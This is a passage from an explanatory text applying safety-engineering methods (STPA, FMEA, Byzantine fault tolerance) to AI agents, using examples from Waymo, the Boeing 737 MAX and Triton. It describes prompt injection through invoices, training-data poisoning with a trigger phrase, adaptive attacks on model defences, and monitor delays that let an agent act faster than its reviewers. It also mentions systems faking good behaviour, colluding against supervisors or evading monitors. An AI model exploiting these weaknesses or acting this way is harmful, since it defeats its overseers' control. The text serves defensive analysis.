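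The practical version is the ratio of the checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors to its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Suppose the invoice agent gets 2% of payments wrong. The company tests a second language model on planted errors and finds that it misses 10% of them, which suggests that 0.2% of payments will go out wrong. If the second model misses 40% of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 4 and the true figure is 0.8%, which the company would not have found from planted errors alone.

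A poor checker can still have a ratio close to 1. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the ratio for the human testers was only about 1.1, yet they added little protection to the automatic check because they caught so few commands.

Ghanem notes that both studies of AI-written programs are preprints awaiting peer review. He also hypothesizes more broadly that models which build, defend and test the same software will fail together.

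### Comparing alignment techniques

Nobody has counted how often techniques for aligning advanced AI fail together, since the failures that matter most would involve systems more capable than today's. Dung and Mai's comparison of seven such techniques is therefore a judgement, based on arguments and on published results about each technique. They ask how each would fare under seven conditions:

- *Cost*: the technique reduces performance so much that developers avoid it.
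- *Leaps*: AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- *Deception*: systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- *Collusion*: AI systems work together against the people supervising them.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- *Hard checking*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
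- *Generalisation*: good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Leaps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | All except cost |
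| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | All except deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | Cost; leaps and collusion are unclear |
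| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the result | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using them together protects much less than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Dung and Mai judge that each covers most of the other's weaknesses and that only generalisation is a clear weakness of both. They acknowledge that whether debate works in practice is still an open question.

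Other analysts could fill in some of the table's entries differently. Dung and Mai describe iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion in their text, but mark it as safe from both in their table. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception may also fail against different deceptive systems, so nobody can derive a β from the table, though it can suggest where to look for one.

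Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. The beta-factor example supports this. Ten safeguards with a β of 10% failed together 1% of the time, and adding an eleventh of the same kind would not change that figure. Adding a safeguard that fails for reasons unrelated to the others would cut it to 0.3%, even if that safeguard failed 30% of the time.

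## Harm without a broken part, and people as the backup

Calculations about combined safeguards start from a list of parts and the probability that each one fails. They therefore leave out accidents in which no part fails, even if the list is complete.

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to the company, hears nothing for a month and sends the bill again under a new number. The agent reads both invoices correctly. The checker compares each one with the supplier's past bills and finds nothing unusual. The approver sees that each draft matches its invoice, and the bank pays twice. To find this accident in advance, an engineer would have had to ask what the whole process must never do, such as pay for the same goods twice, and then look for whoever was supposed to prevent it, rather than ask how each part could break.

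### Two standards for road vehicles

The car industry has a separate standard for each kind of problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, whether from a broken wire or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though these systems work as built. The standard's term for the causes is "functional insufficiencies", which means that either the specification leaves something out or the equipment does not perform well enough for the task.

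ISO 26262 covers a failed cable to a car's camera, while ISO 21448 covers cases where the camera works but can't make out a white lorry against a bright sky, or where nobody specified what the car should do at a traffic light with no power. A carmaker has to deal with both kinds of problem. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) states that acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. The standard's 2019 predecessor, which ISO has withdrawn, also covered reasonably foreseeable misuse.

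ISO wrote these standards for vehicles, but the distinction is useful for other AI systems. When a language model misreads an invoice, usually nothing has malfunctioned. The servers are running, and the model is the one its developer trained and tested. It isn't good enough at reading that invoice. An analysis that covers only malfunctions therefore leaves out most of the model's own errors.

### Methods built for parts that wear out

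Many analysts nevertheless use methods designed for hardware when they assess AI. The best known is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and what would follow. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that such methods are poorly suited to AI.

Khlaaf's argument starts from hardware, which fails when, for example, a relay wears out or radiation upsets a chip. Engineers have records of how often such failures happen and how long repairs take. Software does not wear out. If two parts of a program wrongly change the same value at the same moment, they will do so whenever those conditions recur, until somebody changes the design. She concludes that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems that cause them.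 Machine learning makes these problems harder to find, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. FMEA also concentrates on component defects, so it misses behaviour that emerges only when components work together.

Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with an AI system doing what its developers intended. Safety engineers look for harm that a system causes while meeting its specification, as the invoice process did when it paid twice.

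The claim about infeasibility goes too far. A fault in a program stays the same, but the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably, so the program fails at some rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini relied on this when they worked out how much testing is needed to support a claim about software. Khlaaf argues more convincingly that a failure rate doesn't show what is wrong with the design. Testers also count only the failures they recognise, and someone who checked each of the two payments against its own invoice would have marked both as correct.

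The hardware methods are also worth keeping. Khlaaf would use FMEA as part of an assessment of the whole system. AI runs on equipment that breaks, and she cites research on a case in which an ordinary software error, a "not a number" value, caused uncontrolled acceleration. FMEA also requires engineers to trace everything a broken part affects, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an assessment omits that step.

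For the wider assessment, Khlaaf proposes describing the conditions an AI system is meant to operate in and assessing its risks separately for each use. She recommends methods such as system-theoretic process analysis for studying how the parts interact.

### STPA, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, whether or not anything broke. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a fictional AI company whose own engineers use a coding agent. They based the company's safeguards on documents that real developers have published. In their analysis, people lose control when they can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

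The analyst begins with *losses*, the outcomes that the people responsible consider unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of trade secrets and the loss of human control over the company's code. The analyst then identifies *hazards*, states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One of the study's eight hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and intervene. This hazard can exist even when every component is working correctly.

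A hazard can be restated as a *constraint*, a condition that the system must maintain. In this case, the overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they can't, a second constraint requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

The next step is the *control structure*, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the feedback it gets. In the study, a safety team can shut down the agent, a software engineer gives the agent tasks and permissions, and the agent writes the code. Each controller has a *process model*, its beliefs about what it controls. Many accidents start with a wrong process model, such as an approver's belief that an outdated supplier list is current.

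In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four standard ways, and the table applies them to the safety team's command to shut down the agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | The shutdown command in the study |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent is producing harmful output and keeps running |
| Somebody gives it when it isn't needed | An agent that was working normally stops |
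| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent has already produced the harmful output |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | None listed |

Stopping an agent that is working properly counts as unsafe because it may leave a job half finished, with the old files deleted and the new ones not yet written. A false alarm can also make staff slower to give or obey the next command.

Finally, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, explanations of how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may decide wrongly despite good information, or its information may be late or false. A correct command may never reach the process, or may arrive but not have the expected effect. Carlucci and colleagues give two main explanations for a late shutdown. Either the safety team sees the problem but takes too long to get permission, or the warning waits in a queue. They also consider that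 automated systems may have already picked up the harmful output by the time the agent stops.

Published accounts report a delay of around 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged session. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take another 180 actions in that time. The damage may already be done by the time the reviewer shuts the agent down, even though the monitor raised the alarm, the reviewer responded as quickly as she normally does, and the shutdown command worked.

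### What the list of failures would have missed

Some of the study's scenarios are breakdowns that any list of failures would include, such as a broken connection between the safety team and the agent. The scenarios about delay are harder to find by checking each part, because whether a half-hour wait is a problem depends on how fast the agent acts.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), to look for ways ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause an accident. They describe a company where exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, someone removes alert rules that have never caught anything, and the amount of code awaiting review grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each change is reasonable, but they all come from the same pressure to get work done, so the safeguards weaken together. A common-cause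 failure rate estimated when the company installed the safeguards would no longer apply.

In another of their examples, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code. Even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation when she should be checking whether the code is safe. The company still has an author and a reviewer, but the reviewer now depends on the author for her idea of what the code does.

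None of this shows that any real company has these problems. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done, and they say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure. A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into roughly 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank the results, because the data for estimating likelihood and severity is not public. A failure list with measured rates is more useful here because it shows an engineer what to fix first. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

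### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Delay in a human backup caused trouble in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it should proceed. The company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

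The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some lights had gone out by noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and the remote staff took longer to answer. A car waits for an answer after requesting confirmation, so some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

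The same procedure can work well on an ordinary day and badly in a blackout. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer up to 40 a minute. If 36 requests arrive each minute, they keep up. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. If requests then fall back to 36 a minute, the queue shrinks by only four cars a minute and takes another 75 minutes to clear. The employees may have answered every request correctly and at their normal speed throughout. Any backup with a fixed number of people will build up a queue like this once requests arrive faster than they can answer.

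Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo cautions that this figure includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles from 2 p.m. to midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The hotline was the backup for when a car was in the way, but according to a summary of a city hearing by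 SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. An engineer who tested one car at one dark traffic light would have found nothing wrong. Stopping to ask is safe for a single car, but not when dozens of cars do it in the same streets. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff might have needed to release them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

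Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo product manager told the hearing that cars there don't need to ask for help at traffic lights that are out, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. This removes the queue by removing the human check when intersections are unusually chaotic. Whether it makes the streets safer depends on how often remote staff had been telling cars not to go.

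### The Boeing 737 MAX

Waymo had too few people to handle the number of requests. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that two trained pilots would recognise a failure and respond correctly within moments.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

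The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS, even if the other did not show one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. That procedure includes cutting power to the stabilizer's motor with two switches and adjusting the stabilizer by hand. Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation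 Administration (FAA).

On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A hazard's category determines how strict the safety requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so the assumption about pilots also affected how much protection the rest of the system needed in case the pilots did not respond as expected.

Boeing tested pilots in a flight simulator, where its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. The test covered the pilots' response to an MCAS activation from any cause, so the engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading.

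On the accident flights, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Neither the simulator test nor the stabilizer assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight whose crew survived. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the entire flight. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew noticed that the aircraft was adjusting itself. The captain cut the power to the stabilizer motor, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three checklists and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. The procedure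 worked, but Boeing had assumed the crew would recognise the problem right away, and they didn't.

The next flight of the same aircraft, Lion Air 610, took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018 with a different crew and the same disagreement between the sensors. The pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died.

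Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described what a false reading could do and told pilots to cut the power to the stabilizer motor and leave it off.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the pilots discussed the two switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But they had not fully reversed the effect of MCAS, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest that the power was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

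The second crash is especially strong evidence against the idea that better instructions can make up for a weak assumption. By then, the FAA had described the failure and the remedy, and the crew seem to have carried out the remedy's central step. But they had to do so while the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had several alarms to attend to.

The NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which were a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It also cited a joint study by the FAA and industry, which warned in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

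The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- It should require Boeing to reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots. Boeing should consider every alert that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- It should require the same for all other transport aircraft certified in the US.
- It should notify regulators in other countries and encourage them to check their own processes.
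- It should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.
- It should then write those methods into its rules and re-examine the assumptions that its guidance allows.
- It should develop design standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first.
- It should then require such tools on transport aircraft.

A failure list might have helped here. If engineers had started from a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and traced its effects through the aircraft, as FMEA requires, they would have listed the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments alongside MCAS. Boeing's simulator test started from the hazard and left out its cause, so it also left out the cause's other effects. An analyst using STPA could make the same mistake by writing "the stabilizer moves" and never asking what else the pilots would be seeing.

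### The approver as a component

The invoice company can apply this to its approver by specifying her capacity, response time and error rate, as it would for any other component. It also has to ask how all three change when something else goes wrong.

Suppose an ordinary invoice takes her two minutes and a flagged one takes ten. On a normal day, the checker flags 10 of 200 invoices, and she needs exactly eight hours. One morning, a faulty update scrambles part of the supplier list, and the checker flags 80. She now has more than 17 hours of work. If she finishes by the evening, she has spent, on average, less than half the necessary time on each invoice, and an error rate that the company measured in a quiet week no longer applies to her work.

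An approver who errs 5% of the time on a normal day may err much more often on the day of the faulty update, well above the roughly 16% at which the robot in the off-switch game stopped deferring. An analyst who multiplies the chance of a bad update by the approver's normal error rate makes the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that share a cause of failure.

Analysts also have to compare her response time with the time available. Suppose the bank can recall a payment for 60 minutes. A warning waits 30 minutes before she opens it, she needs ten minutes to investigate, and the finance manager takes 15 to authorise a recall. That leaves the company five minutes to spare. If the faulty update doubles the wait in the queue, the company misses the deadline by 25 minutes even though everyone has done their job.

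In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, a rare direct measurement of how well people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions, testers missed most of the planted commands and did worse as the prompts added up. But each tester saw one dangerous command in an otherwise normal session, much as Boeing's simulator test presented the dangerous event without the other signs of a failure. The experiment doesn't show whether a real failure, with several things obviously wrong, would make people more alert or overwhelm them. Carlucci and colleagues list overtrust in automation among their loss scenarios but did not measure how often it leads a reviewer to miss something.

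To find out, the company could scramble the supplier list in a copy of its system and let the effects play out, including the flood of flags, the rejected transfers and the phone calls from suppliers. It would then record how long the staff take to identify the cause and to stop the payments, and how much money would have left by then. This is fault injection again, but the tester introduces the fault where it would start in practice and includes the people in the system under test. She should not warn the staff beforehand, or she will measure how they perform when they expect a failure.

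San Francisco's SFMTA similarly wants regulators to require driverless car companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, on paper and, where an agency requests it, on the road, and to update the plans as their fleets grow. Between exercises, a company can watch for signs that its assumption about staff is becoming less true. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how long staff take to intervene after an alert, the amount of AI-written work for each reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. For the invoice company, the first warning might be that the approver now gets 300 invoices a day but works the same hours, which leaves less time to check each one.

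## From accidental failure to compromise by an attacker

If f(x) is the chance that a safeguard, such as an approver, fails on input x, its ordinary failure rate is the average of f(x) over the inputs that arrive in normal use. An attacker chooses x, so the relevant figure is the largest f(x) he can find. In the earlier example, two automatic checkers both missed the same bad invoice 1 time in 400, because only 1% of bad invoices were the awkward kind that each checker misses half the time. A fraudster who learns what makes an invoice awkward sends only that kind, and both checkers then miss 1 in 4. In four independent attempts, he has a 68% chance of getting at least one invoice past both checkers.

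Past failure rates therefore predict little about future attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks tested at the time.

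*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 949 attacks succeeded against agents built on GPT-5.5 with no added defence. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate has an upper limit of 0.4%, but it accounts only for chance variation among attacks like those tested, not for a better attack. The paper warns against reading the result as general robustness, and cites a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model they tried.

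An attacker can also defeat checks that rely on comparison. Engineers often detect a broken instrument by comparing it with a second one, since two broken instruments rarely show the same wrong value. An attacker who controls both instruments can make them agree. Similarly, if a clerk checks a new bank account by phoning the number on the invoice, a fraudster who wrote the invoice can answer and confirm the account.

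### Three generals and a traitor

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how many honest parts a system needs when some of the others may lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others an order to attack or retreat. Any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

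- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, all loyal lieutenants obey the order he sent.

The messages are oral, so a traitor can say anything to anyone. But every message that is sent arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it and notices if an expected message is missing.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack.

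Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order he received. Lieutenant 1 has heard the same things as before, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he must attack in this one too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the commander's order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants have done different things, which breaks the first condition.

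Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he heard. Each lieutenant then has three reports, one direct and two relayed, and follows the majority, or retreats if there isn't one. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and accurately relay what he told them. They all have the same three reports, so they make the same decision, even if the commander told each of them something different.

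Tolerating k traitors takes at least 3k + 1 generals. To see why six generals cannot tolerate two traitors, suppose that they could. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method for six would let three generals tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also give a method that works whenever there are 3k + 1 generals, but the number of messages grows quickly, from 9 per order with four generals to 156 with seven.

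Signatures reduce the number of generals needed. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, three generals can tolerate one traitor. The two lieutenants show each other their signed orders, and if the commander signed two different ones, they both know he is the traitor and follow the same default order. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the traitor has not stolen anyone else's signing key.

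Processors can also agree on a bad order. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that all the working processors use the same value. If the input is a forged invoice, four working computers that agree on its contents will all approve it.

### Why copies of one model do not count separately

The guarantee of the 3k + 1 rule holds only if there are at most k traitors, so the analyst has to justify that limit. For accidental faults, she can often do this by showing that the parts fail independently. Rushby considers independence a reasonable assumption for physical hardware faults but a more questionable one for design faults, which identical parts share.

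Copies of one AI model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. If the company has four copies read the same invoice and vote, an instruction hidden in the invoice that takes over one copy is likely to take over the others. Using seven copies or seventy would not help, because the number of compromised copies would rise with the total.

The copies don't always respond in the same way, since a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that an attack takes over each copy 30% of the time, independently of the others. A group of four can tolerate one compromised copy, but the attack has a 35% chance of taking over at least two, so the group's guarantee fails more often than a single copy would. If the success rate against each copy rises to 90%, the guarantee fails 99.6% of the time. Models from different companies would be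 harder to take over together, though similar models also make similar mistakes.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

Process plants have dealt with a version of this problem. A petrochemical plant usually has one computer system that runs the process and another, the safety instrumented system, that shuts it down if conditions such as pressure become dangerous. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system at a plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram its controllers with malware now known as Triton.

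The security company FireEye described the attack that December. A check between a controller's redundant processors had failed, and the plant had shut itself down safely, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. A US indictment made public in 2022 alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal.

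Each controller had three processors that voted. Voting protects a plant when one processor breaks, but it protects much less against someone who can load a new program into all three. The controllers also had a key switch that could block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

The attack broke an assumption behind the standard risk calculation. If the pressure gets out of control once in ten years and the safety system fails on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, multiplying the two gives one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safety system is no more likely to be out of action when the pressure rises than at any other time. An attacker who controls both systems disables the safety controller first and then raises the pressure, so the safety system fails every time. If an attack like this succeeds once in 500 years, it causes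 twenty times as many accidents as the original calculation predicted, and a more reliable controller would hardly change the total.

Some safety engineers had anticipated this. *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, a 2013 paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, argued for an approach in which an analyst goes back through the argument that a system is safe and asks whether an attacker could make each step false. For the plant, she would ask who can change the controllers' programs, from which computers, and whether the same person could also reach the system that runs the process.

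The standards had begun to change too. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 called for an analysis of security threats where malicious action was reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511, which applies the same principles to process plants, has required a security risk assessment of the safety system since its second edition in 2016, the year before the attack. Revising a standard does not in itself protect plants built to an older edition. A later technical report, IEC TR 63069 (2019), gives guidance on keeping security and safety measures from undermining each other. They can easily conflict because security patches need to go out quickly, but engineers have to retest a safety program whenever it changes.

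### Stolen weights

AI developers protect the public from a dangerous model partly with safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and the ability to close a customer's account. An analysis that relies on these safeguards assumes that the developer controls every copy of the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards, so theft is a common cause of failure for all of them. The thief can also undo much of the model's safety training by training it further.

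The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal or misuse weights and defines five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
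| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, but its policy then explicitly excluded attacks by states that target the company in particular. That exclusion leaves out much of what the report's security levels 4 and 5 are supposed to cover. An analyst who assumes the weights won't be stolen should say which level the developer has reached, and treat theft by a state as possible unless the developer can show otherwise. If the developer publishes the weights, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the risk of theft, because everyone already has access to them.

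The analysis then also needs to include an assessment of what a thief could do with the model without any outer safeguards, and a probability of theft. This probability accumulates over time because nobody can take a stolen copy back. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the chance that somebody else has a copy after five years is 23%.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from across the internet, some of which an attacker may have written. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents matter less as the amount of good text grows. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, included researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

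Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers don't know whether this holds for much larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish, which may be harder to plant.

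Anyone who argues that poisoning is unlikely because an attacker can't control a meaningful percentage of the training data is assuming that clean data will dilute the poisoned documents. In these experiments, the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data.

Poisoning also undermines testing. If the model misbehaves only on a phrase the attacker chose, random tests will almost never include that phrase, but the attacker can use it at any time. The analyst therefore also has to consider where the training data came from, who could have altered it, and what the surrounding system would let the model do if someone activated a hidden behaviour that testing missed.

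### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

An agent that reads invoices takes in text from strangers, and analysts usually assume that it will treat this text as information about a payment. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* why this assumption is weak. The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of an email in one stream of text, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow the instructions while treating the email only as information.

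The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model does not separate the two internally. The NCSC warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advises organisations to make attacks harder and to design systems so that a successful attack does limited damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

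To account for compromise, the analyst has to assume that whoever wrote the last email the agent read may be choosing what it does next. She then has to list everything the agent has permission to do, not just occasional mistakes such as misreading a number.

### Limiting what a compromised model can do

That list should be short. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and draft payments, but not to edit the supplier list, send email to outsiders or approve its own drafts. The NCSC mentions a useful rule of thumb for agents that read outside material: while handling someone's text, an agent should have no more privileges than that person.

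Limits like these let the analyst calculate the maximum loss even when she can't estimate its probability. If the bank lets the agent transfer no more than $20,000 a day, and somebody reviews the account every two days, an attacker with full control of the agent can take about $40,000 before anyone notices. That figure holds however clever or gullible the model is, provided the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't change it.

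Testers can check the limits without first finding an attack that works. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that applies fault injection to compromise. It assumes the model is already compromised. Testers insert a malicious action directly into the agent's output and record whether the controls around the agent stop it.

Such a test also needs a comparison without the controls. In *Bounded Agents*, some of the injected actions did no harm even in an unprotected system, for example because the agent had not yet seen the data that the attack needed. One type of attack failed every time without any defence, so its failure with the controls on is no evidence that they work.

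### Separating untrusted data from decisions

Permissions alone don't protect an agent that must make payments, since an attacker can misuse the permission it needs. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to deal with this problem. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models.

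Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay today's invoices. The first model, called the privileged model, receives her request but not the contents of the invoices. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts the supplier and amount from each, finds the supplier's account and sends the payment. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the invoices and fills in the supplier and amount, but it can't use any tools. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that sends email and the quarantined model can't add one.

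The attacker can still influence the values that the quarantined model returns. If the program takes the account number from the invoice, an attacker who controls the invoice can redirect the payment to their own account without changing the program. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might allow payments only to account numbers from the approved supplier list.

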